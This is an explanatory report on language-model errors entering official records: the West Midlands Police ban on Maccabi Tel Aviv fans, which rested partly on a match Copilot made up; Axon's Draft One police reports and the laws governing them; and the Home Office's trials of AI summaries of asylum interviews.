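| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
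| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and no significant disorder occurred outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver, plus attacks on vehicles |
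| They threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

An interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke attributed none of the other seven statements to AI, although several resemble a language model's mistakes. The claim about the river misattributes the attack, presenting the victim as the attacker. The figure of 5,000 officers seems to belong to a different match, in Paris, which the Dutch commanders say they mentioned in the same conversation. The force's own records put the Amsterdam figure at about 2,000. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption", according to the Home Affairs Committee.

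Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had gone to Amsterdam to find out what happened. In UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing on 1 December, he suggests that someone arrived at the crowd of 500 or so by adding together two groups described in Dutch reports. One was about 400 Israeli fans in a casino, whom a hostile group was waiting to ambush, and the other was a group of 50 to 70 who clashed with taxi drivers. People can make this kind of error without a chatbot.

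AI may have contributed more to the report than Cooke's list shows. The Committee later saw confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The MPs did not identify these claims, so the figure of one AI error in eight is a minimum.

### Confirmation bias and AI errors together

Cooke's main finding was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He thought it affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly officers presented them. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

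The errors support this diagnosis. The West Ham error is neutral, but all seven errors about Amsterdam make the disorder seem worse or the visitors more threatening. If each error were equally likely to exaggerate or understate, all seven would exaggerate by chance once in 128 times. That figure overstates the case somewhat, because Cooke chose which errors to list and several of them concern the same incidents.

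Bias of this kind can also skew the output of a tool whose errors have no slant. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors, five that exaggerate a threat and five that play it down. Officers who expect trouble catch four of the five that play it down, because these look wrong to them, but only one of the five that exaggerate. Four of the five remaining errors then exaggerate the threat. At that rate, the chance that seven remaining errors would all exaggerate the threat is about 21%, compared with less than 1% if officers caught both kinds equally often. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a detection rate measured on neutral errors can overstate how many errors people will catch in a document that supports a decision they favour.

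The wording of a question can also slant the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot what violence Maccabi fans committed in Amsterdam has already assumed that they committed some. Guildford's letter gives the subject of the September search but not its wording, and the Committee did not publish the query about Amsterdam.

### Whether AI caused the ban

The false match almost certainly did not cause the ban. The force had it on file for nearly four weeks while still planning to admit the fans, and did not mention it in either of the oral briefings that preceded the group's decision. The passage that Mann read out to MPs also contains no reason to exclude anyone, only the claim that the match took place and was Maccabi's last in the UK. In a Commons debate in February, a member of the Home Affairs Committee nevertheless described the match as one of the reasons for the ban (Parallel Parliament,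 2026).

The claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss as an influence on the decision. The gold commander's letter of 10 October reached the chair six days before the decision, and the Committee believes that some of the letter's questionable content came from an AI search. Officers left the inaccuracies out of the briefing on 16 October, but Cooke points out that they "would of course have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds" when the two decided what to recommend. An error from Copilot could therefore have influenced the decision even though nobody repeated it at the meeting.

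There is good reason to doubt that it had much influence. The chair wrote on 9 October asking for a "slightly more clear rationale" for the force's preference, so the force already preferred a ban before it sent the letter. Copilot's claims could have helped to form that preference only if someone ran the Amsterdam query early enough, and the Committee gave no date for the query.

The force had other grounds for its recommendation. It had received intelligence that some local people wanted to "arm" themselves against the visitors, and it remembered serious disorder by fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw in 2023. A Dutch officer had said that his force would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although Dutch police later explained that this was because of the behaviour of both sides. The force might well have made the same recommendation without any of the AI-generated claims.

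The decision was still close. The national football policing unit reviewed it at Guildford's request and reported 16 days before the match. According to Elliott's *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the reviewers thought the "least worst" option was to admit fewer fans, but they did not rule out keeping the ban.

The written report may have mattered more to what happened next. On 24 October the group had the report and a chance to reverse its advice, and the ban stayed. This may explain why the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The decision had been made eight days earlier, so the briefing cannot have underpinned it, but it could have helped to keep the ban in place. Elliott reports that the club had said many of its supporters would stay away out of fear for their safety,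 so even this effect may have been small.

### The checks the force skipped

Deloitte's team used an approved tool for a task its client had not approved. In Birmingham, the tool itself was not approved, and the force was still considering whether to allow AI.

The force had a procedure for assessing information that should have tested the report's contents. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, who had spoken to the Dutch commanders, explained it to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that information is anything that might help with a decision, including open sources and conversations with other officers, and that it becomes intelligence only after someone has assessed it. Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing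 the report. The force therefore relied on material it had not properly validated.

This diagnosis fits the West Ham match less well than it seems to, because the force's own intelligence manager ran the Copilot search that produced the false match. Sending a claim through the right department protects against errors only if someone there checks it.

West Midlands Police could easily have checked whether the match took place. According to the account Guildford gave in January, which Computing reports, an officer had searched the football intelligence systems for earlier matches, found nothing and then "basically Googled". The empty result was a warning, because the police in London would have kept a record if Maccabi had played there only two years earlier. Mann told MPs that he would have expected someone to ask the Metropolitan Police, London's force, how the visit had gone. That call would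 have exposed the error at once. It could also have led West Midlands Police to a report that Mann said the Metropolitan Police had on Maccabi's real last match in the UK, which was against Chelsea, with 3,000 Maccabi fans present.

He also recalled that West Ham beat the Greek club Olympiacos on that date, and he thought Maccabi were playing a Ukrainian team. Copilot may have combined two real fixtures into one that never took place, much as the false references in Deloitte's report mixed up real names and titles.

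The advisory group was the last check before the decision. The Committee criticised it for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke put more of the blame on the force, whose officers argued so emphatically that the group had "little or no option" but to agree. Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". He was right to ask, but he could not easily tell from the report which of its statements were weak.

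### How a search result lost its origin

On 5 September the intelligence manager knew that the West Ham match came from a chatbot's answer to a quick question. Seven weeks later the match appeared in a police report alongside material from Dutch commanders and from assessed intelligence. This could happen without anyone lying, because someone copied the statement without recording its source, and it passed from the intelligence manager's email into the silver commander's plan and then into the report. The silver commander submitted the final report with approval from the most senior level of the force.

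Readers decide what to check partly by where a statement comes from. In an invented example, a report makes 100 claims, of which 95 come from assessed intelligence and are wrong 1% of the time, and five come from a chatbot and are wrong 20% of the time. On average the report contains about two errors, one of them among the five chatbot claims. If the author spends a few seconds labelling those five, a reader can expect to find that error with five checks. Without the labels, a reader who checks claims at random needs about 51 checks to expect to find one error.

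When a report doesn't say where its material came from, readers assume a source, and they may be wrong. The *Sunday Times* obtained what Cooke believes was the written report and asked the Dutch police about it. The Dutch police did not recognise some of its contents, which did not surprise Cooke, because only some of the material came from the meeting with them.

Guildford made a similar mistake when MPs questioned him about Amsterdam on 1 December. He defended the disputed claims by saying he had no concern about the integrity of the officer who spoke to the Dutch police, or about what that officer had documented. If some of the claims came from Copilot, the officer's honesty was not evidence that they were true. The claims that came from the meeting are also hard to trace, because nobody recorded it and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after typing them up eight days later.

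One officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its key media messages from the silver commander's report. On 21 November the force wrote to the Committee that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had "deliberately targeted Muslim communities". Within a month, text from an internal briefing had become evidence to Parliament, and the MPs who received it were even less able to judge where each sentence came from.

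### Three explanations to Parliament

The force could not readily say where the match had come from. On 1 December Guildford told MPs that it resulted from "social media scraping", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. When an MP asked whether someone had put the result of an AI search in the document, he denied it. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search.

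He corrected himself in a letter of 12 January, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*. He wrote that he had learned about Copilot only the previous Friday, and that until then both he and the gold commander had believed Google was the only source. He later described two searches, one by the officer responsible for football using Google and one by the intelligence manager using Copilot. The earlier explanation was therefore partly true, which may have made it easier to believe.

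The Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. They said his failure to find out showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". An audit trail of the kind some police forces now keep for AI-drafted reports would have let the force answer the MPs' question in minutes, provided someone had kept the Copilot search and linked it to the sentence.

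### What followed

On the day of Cooke's letter, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Independent's *UK government urges police official to quit over ban*. She had no power to dismiss him, but he retired within days. His temporary successor, Scott Green, fully accepted the findings on confirmation bias, and the force suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*.

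The Committee published its report on 22 February 2026. It agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias and added that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received. Cooke's findings remained provisional. He planned to brief the Home Secretary again before he left office at the end of March, and his inspectors still had six other forces to visit. The government was still waiting for further inspections when it responded to the Committee in April, according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026).

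By late August the IOPC was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. The member of staff is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and then done nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Two of the officers face questions over the accuracy or oversight of the written report. The investigators have not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

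Suspending Copilot would have kept the West Ham match out of the report, along with any claims about Amsterdam that came from the same tool. It would not have stopped an officer from presenting an assumption as a figure of 5,000 Dutch police. It also does not remove AI from quick searches, because Google now places AI-written summaries above many results. An officer who "basically Googled" could copy a model's answer into a plan without opening a chatbot.

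## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

West Midlands Police got its non-existent match from a general-purpose chatbot that the force had not approved. Police forces in the United States can buy products designed to draft reports. Axon, the largest maker of body-worn cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a police report's narrative, the prose account of what happened. Truleo sells a similar product, according to the COPS Office, a branch of the US Justice Department that supports local policing.

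Automated drafting appeals to police because it can save time. Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search with his dog, but had Draft One write the first version instead.

### From the recording to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer drafts a report from body-camera audio. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer picks the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length, usually 300 to 500 words. The software then suggests details that the transcript may lack, which the officer can type or dictate. The model turns all of this into a narrative, which the officer inserts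 into the report or discards.

The draft may have a gap marked INSERT where the recording lacks something the report needs, and the software rejects the report until the officer has dealt with the gap. Before filing, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection". The standard wording adds that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

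Departments can switch on two safeguards against officers signing reports without reading them. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a reference to a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them requires no knowledge of the incident, so this shows only that someone read the draft. The other safeguard requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Text typed into an INSERT gap counts, so an officer can meet a 10% minimum on a 400-word draft by filling four gaps with ten words each, without correcting any sentences.

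Checking a draft properly requires comparing it with the recording, which the software can display beside it. However, when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the footage. Someone who checks a draft against only the transcript can catch the language model's mistakes but will miss many transcription errors.

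By default, Draft One is off for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest. A department can turn it on for both.

### What the sound leaves out

Axon's Draft One works from speech and ignores the video, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated the product in 2025. A gesture, a smell of alcohol or the distance between two people gets into the draft only if someone describes it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate what they see and repeat what people tell them. It also advises them to translate aloud when someone speaks another language, because the product supports only English.

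Advising officers to narrate and translate aloud affects the evidence as well as the draft. An officer who says "he's reaching for his waistband" so that the software picks it up adds an interpretation to the recording, and the recording may later seem to confirm the report. When an officer translates aloud, the draft may repeat the officer's mistakes, as AI scribes repeated many interpreters' mistakes in clinic notes.

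The microphone also picks up sound unrelated to the incident. Mahony, in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*, reports that a camera in Utah recorded *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background of a traffic stop, and the generated report said that an officer had "turned into a frog". Nobody would be jailed because of that error, but Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a more dangerous one, which Australian police found while testing Draft One on a past case. The draft said that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had actually said there were "no threats or anything like that".

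### Who relies on a police report

The police report is often the only official account of an incident, and *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) lists the decisions it shapes. A judge may use it to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and whether to hold them before trial. Prosecutors rely on it when choosing a charge, and both sides use it in plea bargaining, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence. At trial, the defence can cross-examine the officer on any difference between the report and the testimony. Insurers also often ask for police reports when settling claims for crashes and thefts.

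Cross-examination is the most thorough of these checks but also the least common. American courts rely on plea bargaining in more than 95% of criminal cases, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, so most reports are never tested this way. In the simple model of review described earlier, the chance that someone acts on an arrest report is high, and they may do so within hours.

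### Whether Draft One saves time

Departments buy the product mainly to save time. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* and KQED report some of the departments' own figures, and Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024) covers a department that gave up on the product. The table lists these accounts alongside the one randomised trial, reported in *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024).

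| Department | Evidence | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Officers' own estimates | 82% less time on reports | The department; Axon advertises the figure |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Average time with and without Draft One | 8 minutes instead of 23 | The department |
| Campbell, California | Savings that officers reported | About 50 hours in the first month | The department |
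| Anchorage, Alaska | Three-month trial | No significant saving | The department |
| Manchester, New Hampshire | Randomised trial with time stamps | No significant saving | No funding; one researcher worked for the department |

In Manchester, the researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and measured the time between opening and submission for 755 reports. In the main analysis, the Draft One group was 30 minutes faster per report, but the standard error implies a 95% range from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. A few reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps because the officer left to answer another call.

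The trial is more informative without the longest 5% of reports. When the researchers dropped them, the control group averaged 47 minutes per report and the Draft One group took three minutes longer, with a range from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. The 15 minutes that Fort Collins says it saves are well outside that range. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, but their other analyses, including one of 6,084 reports over a full year, also found no significant effect.

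Adams and colleagues suggest that the narrative is only part of the work. Officers also enter data about every witness and piece of property, and many already use templates for common offences. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* adds that officers spent a good deal of time cutting irrelevant material from the drafts, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts the software had missed. If so, the result is partly good news, because it means officers were reviewing the drafts. A department that saves 15 minutes a report should find out how much checking its officers still do.

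Officers' own impressions of time saved are less reliable than time stamps. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a survey after the trial, 48% of participants who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Axon's (2025) claim that agencies consistently report savings also relies on user surveys. A 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that officers using a different AI tool spent 18.5 minutes longer per incident, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes AI-drafted police reports.

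### Whether the reports are any better

According to Adams and colleagues, Axon's own study found that Draft One's reports had better terminology and coherence than those officers wrote themselves, and were about as complete, neutral and objective. Adams and colleagues called for independent verification.

Adams and other researchers later gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which involved Draft One, to 92 police supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving such reports. The supervisors were not told which reports involved AI and guessed no better than a coin flip. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The study's abstract names no funder.

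The accuracy result could still be due to chance, because the sample was only twenty reports and the supervisors rated six qualities. If the ratings were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. All six estimates went against the AI reports, but the same people scored the same documents each time, so this is weaker evidence than six separate results would be. The supervisors were also not at the incidents, so their ratings measure only how accurate the reports seemed.

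More troubling, the supervisors approved about 22% of both kinds of report, even though they judged the AI reports less accurate and less complete. The ACLU takes the low ratings as evidence that experienced managers see through the software's authoritative style, but these managers did not reject the AI reports more often. Boehme and colleagues report that the Manchester supervisors who answered the survey after the trial thought the tool had improved quality and completeness. This difference is a reason to prefer blind ratings.

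### The draft that disappeared

Supervisors can't learn much about the software's errors from finished reports, because officers have already edited them. They need the first draft, which Axon's Draft One discarded until the end of 2025. EFF reviewed Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies and found that it was often impossible to tell the model's text from the officer's. If an officer copied the narrative into another company's records system, the draft was lost when the browser window closed. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the model or the officer wrote.

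Some departments could not list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the tool's name, which it required officers to mention in the text.

An Axon product manager said at a public roundtable that the company did not store the draft "by design", since "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Prosecutors in the United States generally have to give the defence evidence that could help it, and a stored draft containing an error might qualify. Another Axon employee argued that officers don't have to keep every draft they type in a word processor. EFF replied that a typed draft comes from one person, while Draft One involves two parties, Axon and the officer. EFF has the better argument,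 because the officer is a witness and the generated draft is an outside account that the officer reads before settling on a version to sign.

Axon has since changed Draft One. According to its guide, the change came in December 2025 and supports new legislation. A department can now keep the original draft, download it later, and run a report on all its officers' use of the product. The retention setting is off by default and available only to American agencies. The software still doesn't save the officer's intermediate edits or the notes the officer typed or dictated before the model wrote the draft.

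### Tracing one false sentence

The false statement from the Australian test, that the suspect had threatened the woman's life, could get into a signed report in at least five ways.

| Where the error began | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The transcription missed the word "no" | The recording and the transcript differ |
| The model misread a correct transcript | The transcript is right and the first draft is wrong |
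| The officer typed it as an extra detail | The officer's notes, which Draft One does not keep |
| The officer added it while editing | The final report has it and the first draft does not |
| The officer read it in the draft and came to remember it | An account the officer gave before reading the draft |

The recording alone shows that the sentence is false, but not whether the microphone, the model or the officer is responsible. A department can fix a bad microphone, but a fault in the model may affect hundreds of other reports, and an officer who invented a threat may have committed a crime. Without the first draft, an officer confronted with the false sentence in court can say that the AI wrote it and they failed to edit it, which EFF points out is a far lesser offence than lying. Honest officers also cannot prove that the software made the mistake if the draft is missing.

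Even with the first draft, the second and third rows of the table are hard to tell apart. If the draft contains the threat and the transcript doesn't, either the model invented it or the officer supplied it in notes that no longer exist. Axon's log records that the officer added something, but not what.

A stored draft can't resolve the issue in the last row of the table. The COPS Office reports that users value these tools for capturing speech that the officer did not notice or does not remember hearing. But the officer then signs the report as an accurate account of their recollection. A use-of-force case depends on what the officer perceived at the time, so including a threat that the camera recorded but the officer didn't hear could make a shooting look more justified than it was. "The language model was not there, only the officer was," Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police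 chiefs, told a conference covered in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*.

As a remedy, the ACLU proposes that officers record their own memories before they see any generated text, according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*. This would work, but officers would then have to write or dictate the account that the software was supposed to write for them.

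### What California requires

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with most of the other rows. The state's public defenders sponsored it, according to California Legislature's *SB 524*, and it applies to every law enforcement agency in the state. PolicyRisk and CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025) summarise its main requirements:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name each AI program used, on each page or clearly in the text, and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
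- **Signature.** The person who prepared the report must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct.
- **First draft.** The agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report. The draft does not count as the officer's statement.
- **Audit trail.** This must identify who used AI and any video or audio that went into the report.
- **Vendors.** A company that processes police data for these reports may not share, sell or otherwise use it, with some exceptions.

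The exceptions cover the agency's own purposes, court orders and some refinement of the system, according to AGORA's *California SB 524*.

Under the rule, the draft is not the officer's statement, so there is one less reason to destroy it. A defence lawyer can still use the draft to show what the software wrote, but can't treat every correction as a change in the officer's story.

The bill was stronger when introduced. According to LegiPlex, that version required agencies to keep every draft before the final report. The first draft is usually enough, since comparing it with the final report shows what changed. But an officer can discard a draft, add details and generate another. Keeping every draft would show whether an officer had kept generating them until the software produced a more useful story.

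An analysis by the California Legislature defines the first draft as a narrative "produced solely by AI". This definition suits a product that works only from a recording, but Draft One's first draft may already include facts the officer typed, in sentences the model wrote.

California agencies must also turn on draft retention, which is off by default. A second setting deletes the draft when the department deletes the recording, and Axon warns departments that keep reports longer than evidence not to use it. According to summaries of the law, the audit trail must identify the recording, which is a weaker requirement than keeping it. A department could therefore keep the first draft and the final report for years after deleting the audio that would show which was right.

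### Other states

Utah acted before California but required less. Its SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that generative AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy, according to EFF. California also makes agencies keep the first draft, so readers can check whether software wrote a given sentence instead of knowing only that it may have.

At least two states, California and Utah, had laws of this kind by July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. In Connecticut, public defenders proposed a stricter law that would have required agencies to keep all drafts and officers to sign for the accuracy of every page. The bill became moot when the state's chief prosecutor, Patrick Griffin, imposed a moratorium on AI-drafted criminal reports, with the support of the police chiefs'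 association and the state police. Mahony reports that Griffin expects the technology to save money but wants agencies to test it and agree on rules first.

### Prosecutors and judges who object

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have told police that they will not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. In a memo that EFF quotes, they say they have "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but hope to rely on such reports in the near future. Police in Fresno, California, consulted the district attorney's office and limited their AI pilot to misdemeanour reports. Their deputy chief called Draft One "nothing more than a template".

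On 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped a driver in Phoenix for going more than 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, six out of six signs of intoxication in an eye test, and open containers in the car. A note at the end of the report said that the AI tool Truleo had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the trooper's account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the driver, writing that the original account was missing and that the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

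According to Pereira and Watts in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, Raul Garcia, who represents the state police agency, replied that troopers still author their reports and must check each draft against the footage. This describes the policy but doesn't answer Fenzel's point, because Fenzel had no way to tell whether the trooper had followed it.

Two weeks later, Fenzel reviewed a Draft One report from Gilbert police. He found no probable cause for felony assault because, according to the narrative, the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about what the AI had contributed. Gilbert police responded that they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns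 law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. Since this was a felony arrest, the department had presumably turned off both of Draft One's default blocks.

If a report is labelled as AI-drafted but the AI's draft is not available, a judge has reason to doubt the report but no way to resolve that doubt. If judges give labelled reports less weight, officers in states without a disclosure law also have a reason to omit the label, and courts will give more weight to reports that conceal the use of AI than to those that disclose it.

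The county attorney's office sent police a sample disclosure, while admitting that it did not know what judges wanted. In the sample, the officer declares that AI helped "solely as an administrative writing aid" with tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that the officer provided all the facts. This could be true of an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy up finished notes. But Draft One takes facts from a transcript and writes the narrative itself, so an officer who signed the sample disclosure for a Draft One report would be making a false statement.

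### Whether police comply

Some California departments have avoided the new duties by not using the software. In December 2025 the San Diego Police Department told officers that it did not authorise any AI tool for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*.

There seems to be no public count of how many departments label AI-drafted reports and keep the drafts. Many departments may find it hard to check their own software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and hardly any technical staff. Outsiders have even less information, because California exempts police narratives from its public records law, as EFF found when it sent requests to dozens of agencies. Defence lawyers can ask for the first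 draft in their own cases, and in many departments they may be the first to find out whether anyone turned on the setting that labels reports and keeps drafts.

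## Interview summaries in asylum and social care cases

A person who asks for asylum in Britain often has little evidence beyond their own account. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interviews them, and the transcript can be 50 pages or longer. A decision-maker then judges whether the account is credible and whether the person needs protection. Since April 2026, the Home Office has used a language model to summarise the transcript for the decision-maker. Many councils use similar software in social work to turn conversations into notes for people's care records.

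A police officer who signs a generated report was at least present at the incident. An asylum decision-maker may be reading about an interview that took place months earlier or that a colleague conducted, so they may have little except the transcript to check the summary against.

### What the asylum trial measured

The Home Office tested the tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, in two decision-making units in 2024. In the first eight-week phase, 60 decision-makers received summaries and 15 worked as usual. In the second, 45 received summaries and 15 again worked as usual. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The table gives the main results from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The head counts in the table are calculated from the evaluation's percentages.

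| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved reviewing a transcript | 23 minutes (32%) | Times that participants logged |
| Summaries with inaccurate or missing information | 9% | Specialists checked every summary before use |
| Users not fully confident in the summaries | 23% | 6 of 26 survey replies |
| Users who got the right amount of information | 42% | 11 of 26 |
| Users who found that it helped them grasp a case quickly | 77% | 20 of 26 |
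| Users who wanted to keep the tool | 65% | 17 of 26 |

The time saving implies an average of about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Participants reported their own times, and the Home Office picked the two units because they were available. The survey figures come from fewer than half of the first phase's users. Only six people replied after the second phase, so the Home Office left their answers out. The 42% comes from a question about the amount of information the tool gave, but it is easy to misread as a measure of accuracy. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, for example, reports that less than half of the caseworkers said the tool gave them "the correct information".

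The specialists removed the faulty 9% of summaries from the trial, and those cases went ahead without one. The Home Office's most reassuring finding, that the tool had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, therefore covers only summaries that had passed an expert's check. Quality checkers sampled decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. This suggests that vetted summaries do no obvious harm, but the trial did not test unvetted ones. If 9% are faulty and the faults are independent, a caseworker who reads 20 unvetted summaries has an 85% chance of reading at least one faulty summary.

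Removing the faulty summaries also meant that the trial could not measure how many of them caseworkers would notice. The Home Office could have learned a lot by testing this on closed cases, using the summaries it knew to be wrong. Instead, it assessed over-reliance by interviewing users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because someone who trusts a summary too much is unlikely to know it.

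The published results do not separate false statements from omissions. The groups were also too small to test fully whether outcomes differed for people with different characteristics, or whether the tool was worth its cost. The Home Office acknowledged these limits and recommended fixing the known problems before a full rollout and evaluating the tool again afterwards.

### What has happened since the rollout

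The tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris, then the responsible minister. Norris described the tool as an aid to casework and said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The Home Office has not published the model's name, but Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

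Alsherif and Deen (2026), an Open Rights Group campaigner and a colleague at SOAS University of London, object in their briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Norris's answer is compatible with this, because a caseworker can read both documents, as the rules require, without comparing them. The caseworker will also already have an idea from the summary of what to look for in the transcript.

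It is also unclear how thoroughly people read the transcript once they have a summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved come from reviewing transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This goes a little too far, because users described the summary as a refresher, and a reader who knows the outline of a story can get through the full version faster without skipping any of it. The Home Office could settle the question by recording which pages of the transcript caseworkers open and for how long.

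Asylum caseworkers have reason to work quickly. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report on the second half of 2025, found that managers focused on productivity, with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. The main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. These findings predate the interview summaries that the same offices now use.

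Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45 of them, or 22%, at the first review. They then reviewed again 56 that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the marking scheme may differ, so the tool has not necessarily got worse. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the group found it unclear what counted as a fail.

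Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate the 22% error rate to within about six percentage points either way, whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But the low coverage matters for the people whose summaries weren't checked. During the trial, specialists read every summary and removed the bad ones. Now, on the group's estimate, they read so few that almost every bad summary reaches a decision-maker.

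Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in its first four months, according to Illingworth. Either the faults are rarer than the specialists' sample suggests, or caseworkers seldom notice or report them. In Christiano's terms, the latency is long, because the people who maintain the tool rarely hear about its errors. The regular quality check on decisions covers whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not the summary.

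Some of the campaigners' other claims are weaker. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* lists an absence of quality assurance for the summaries among its findings, although it also reports the results of the specialists' checks. The group also calculates that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% after April compared with the same period in 2025. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims all affect that number, so the fall does not show that the tool slows decisions.

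The borders inspectorate may now investigate the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate told WIRED that it was aware of concerns about them and had earlier found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one varied. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that it has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

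### Notes of conversations in social work

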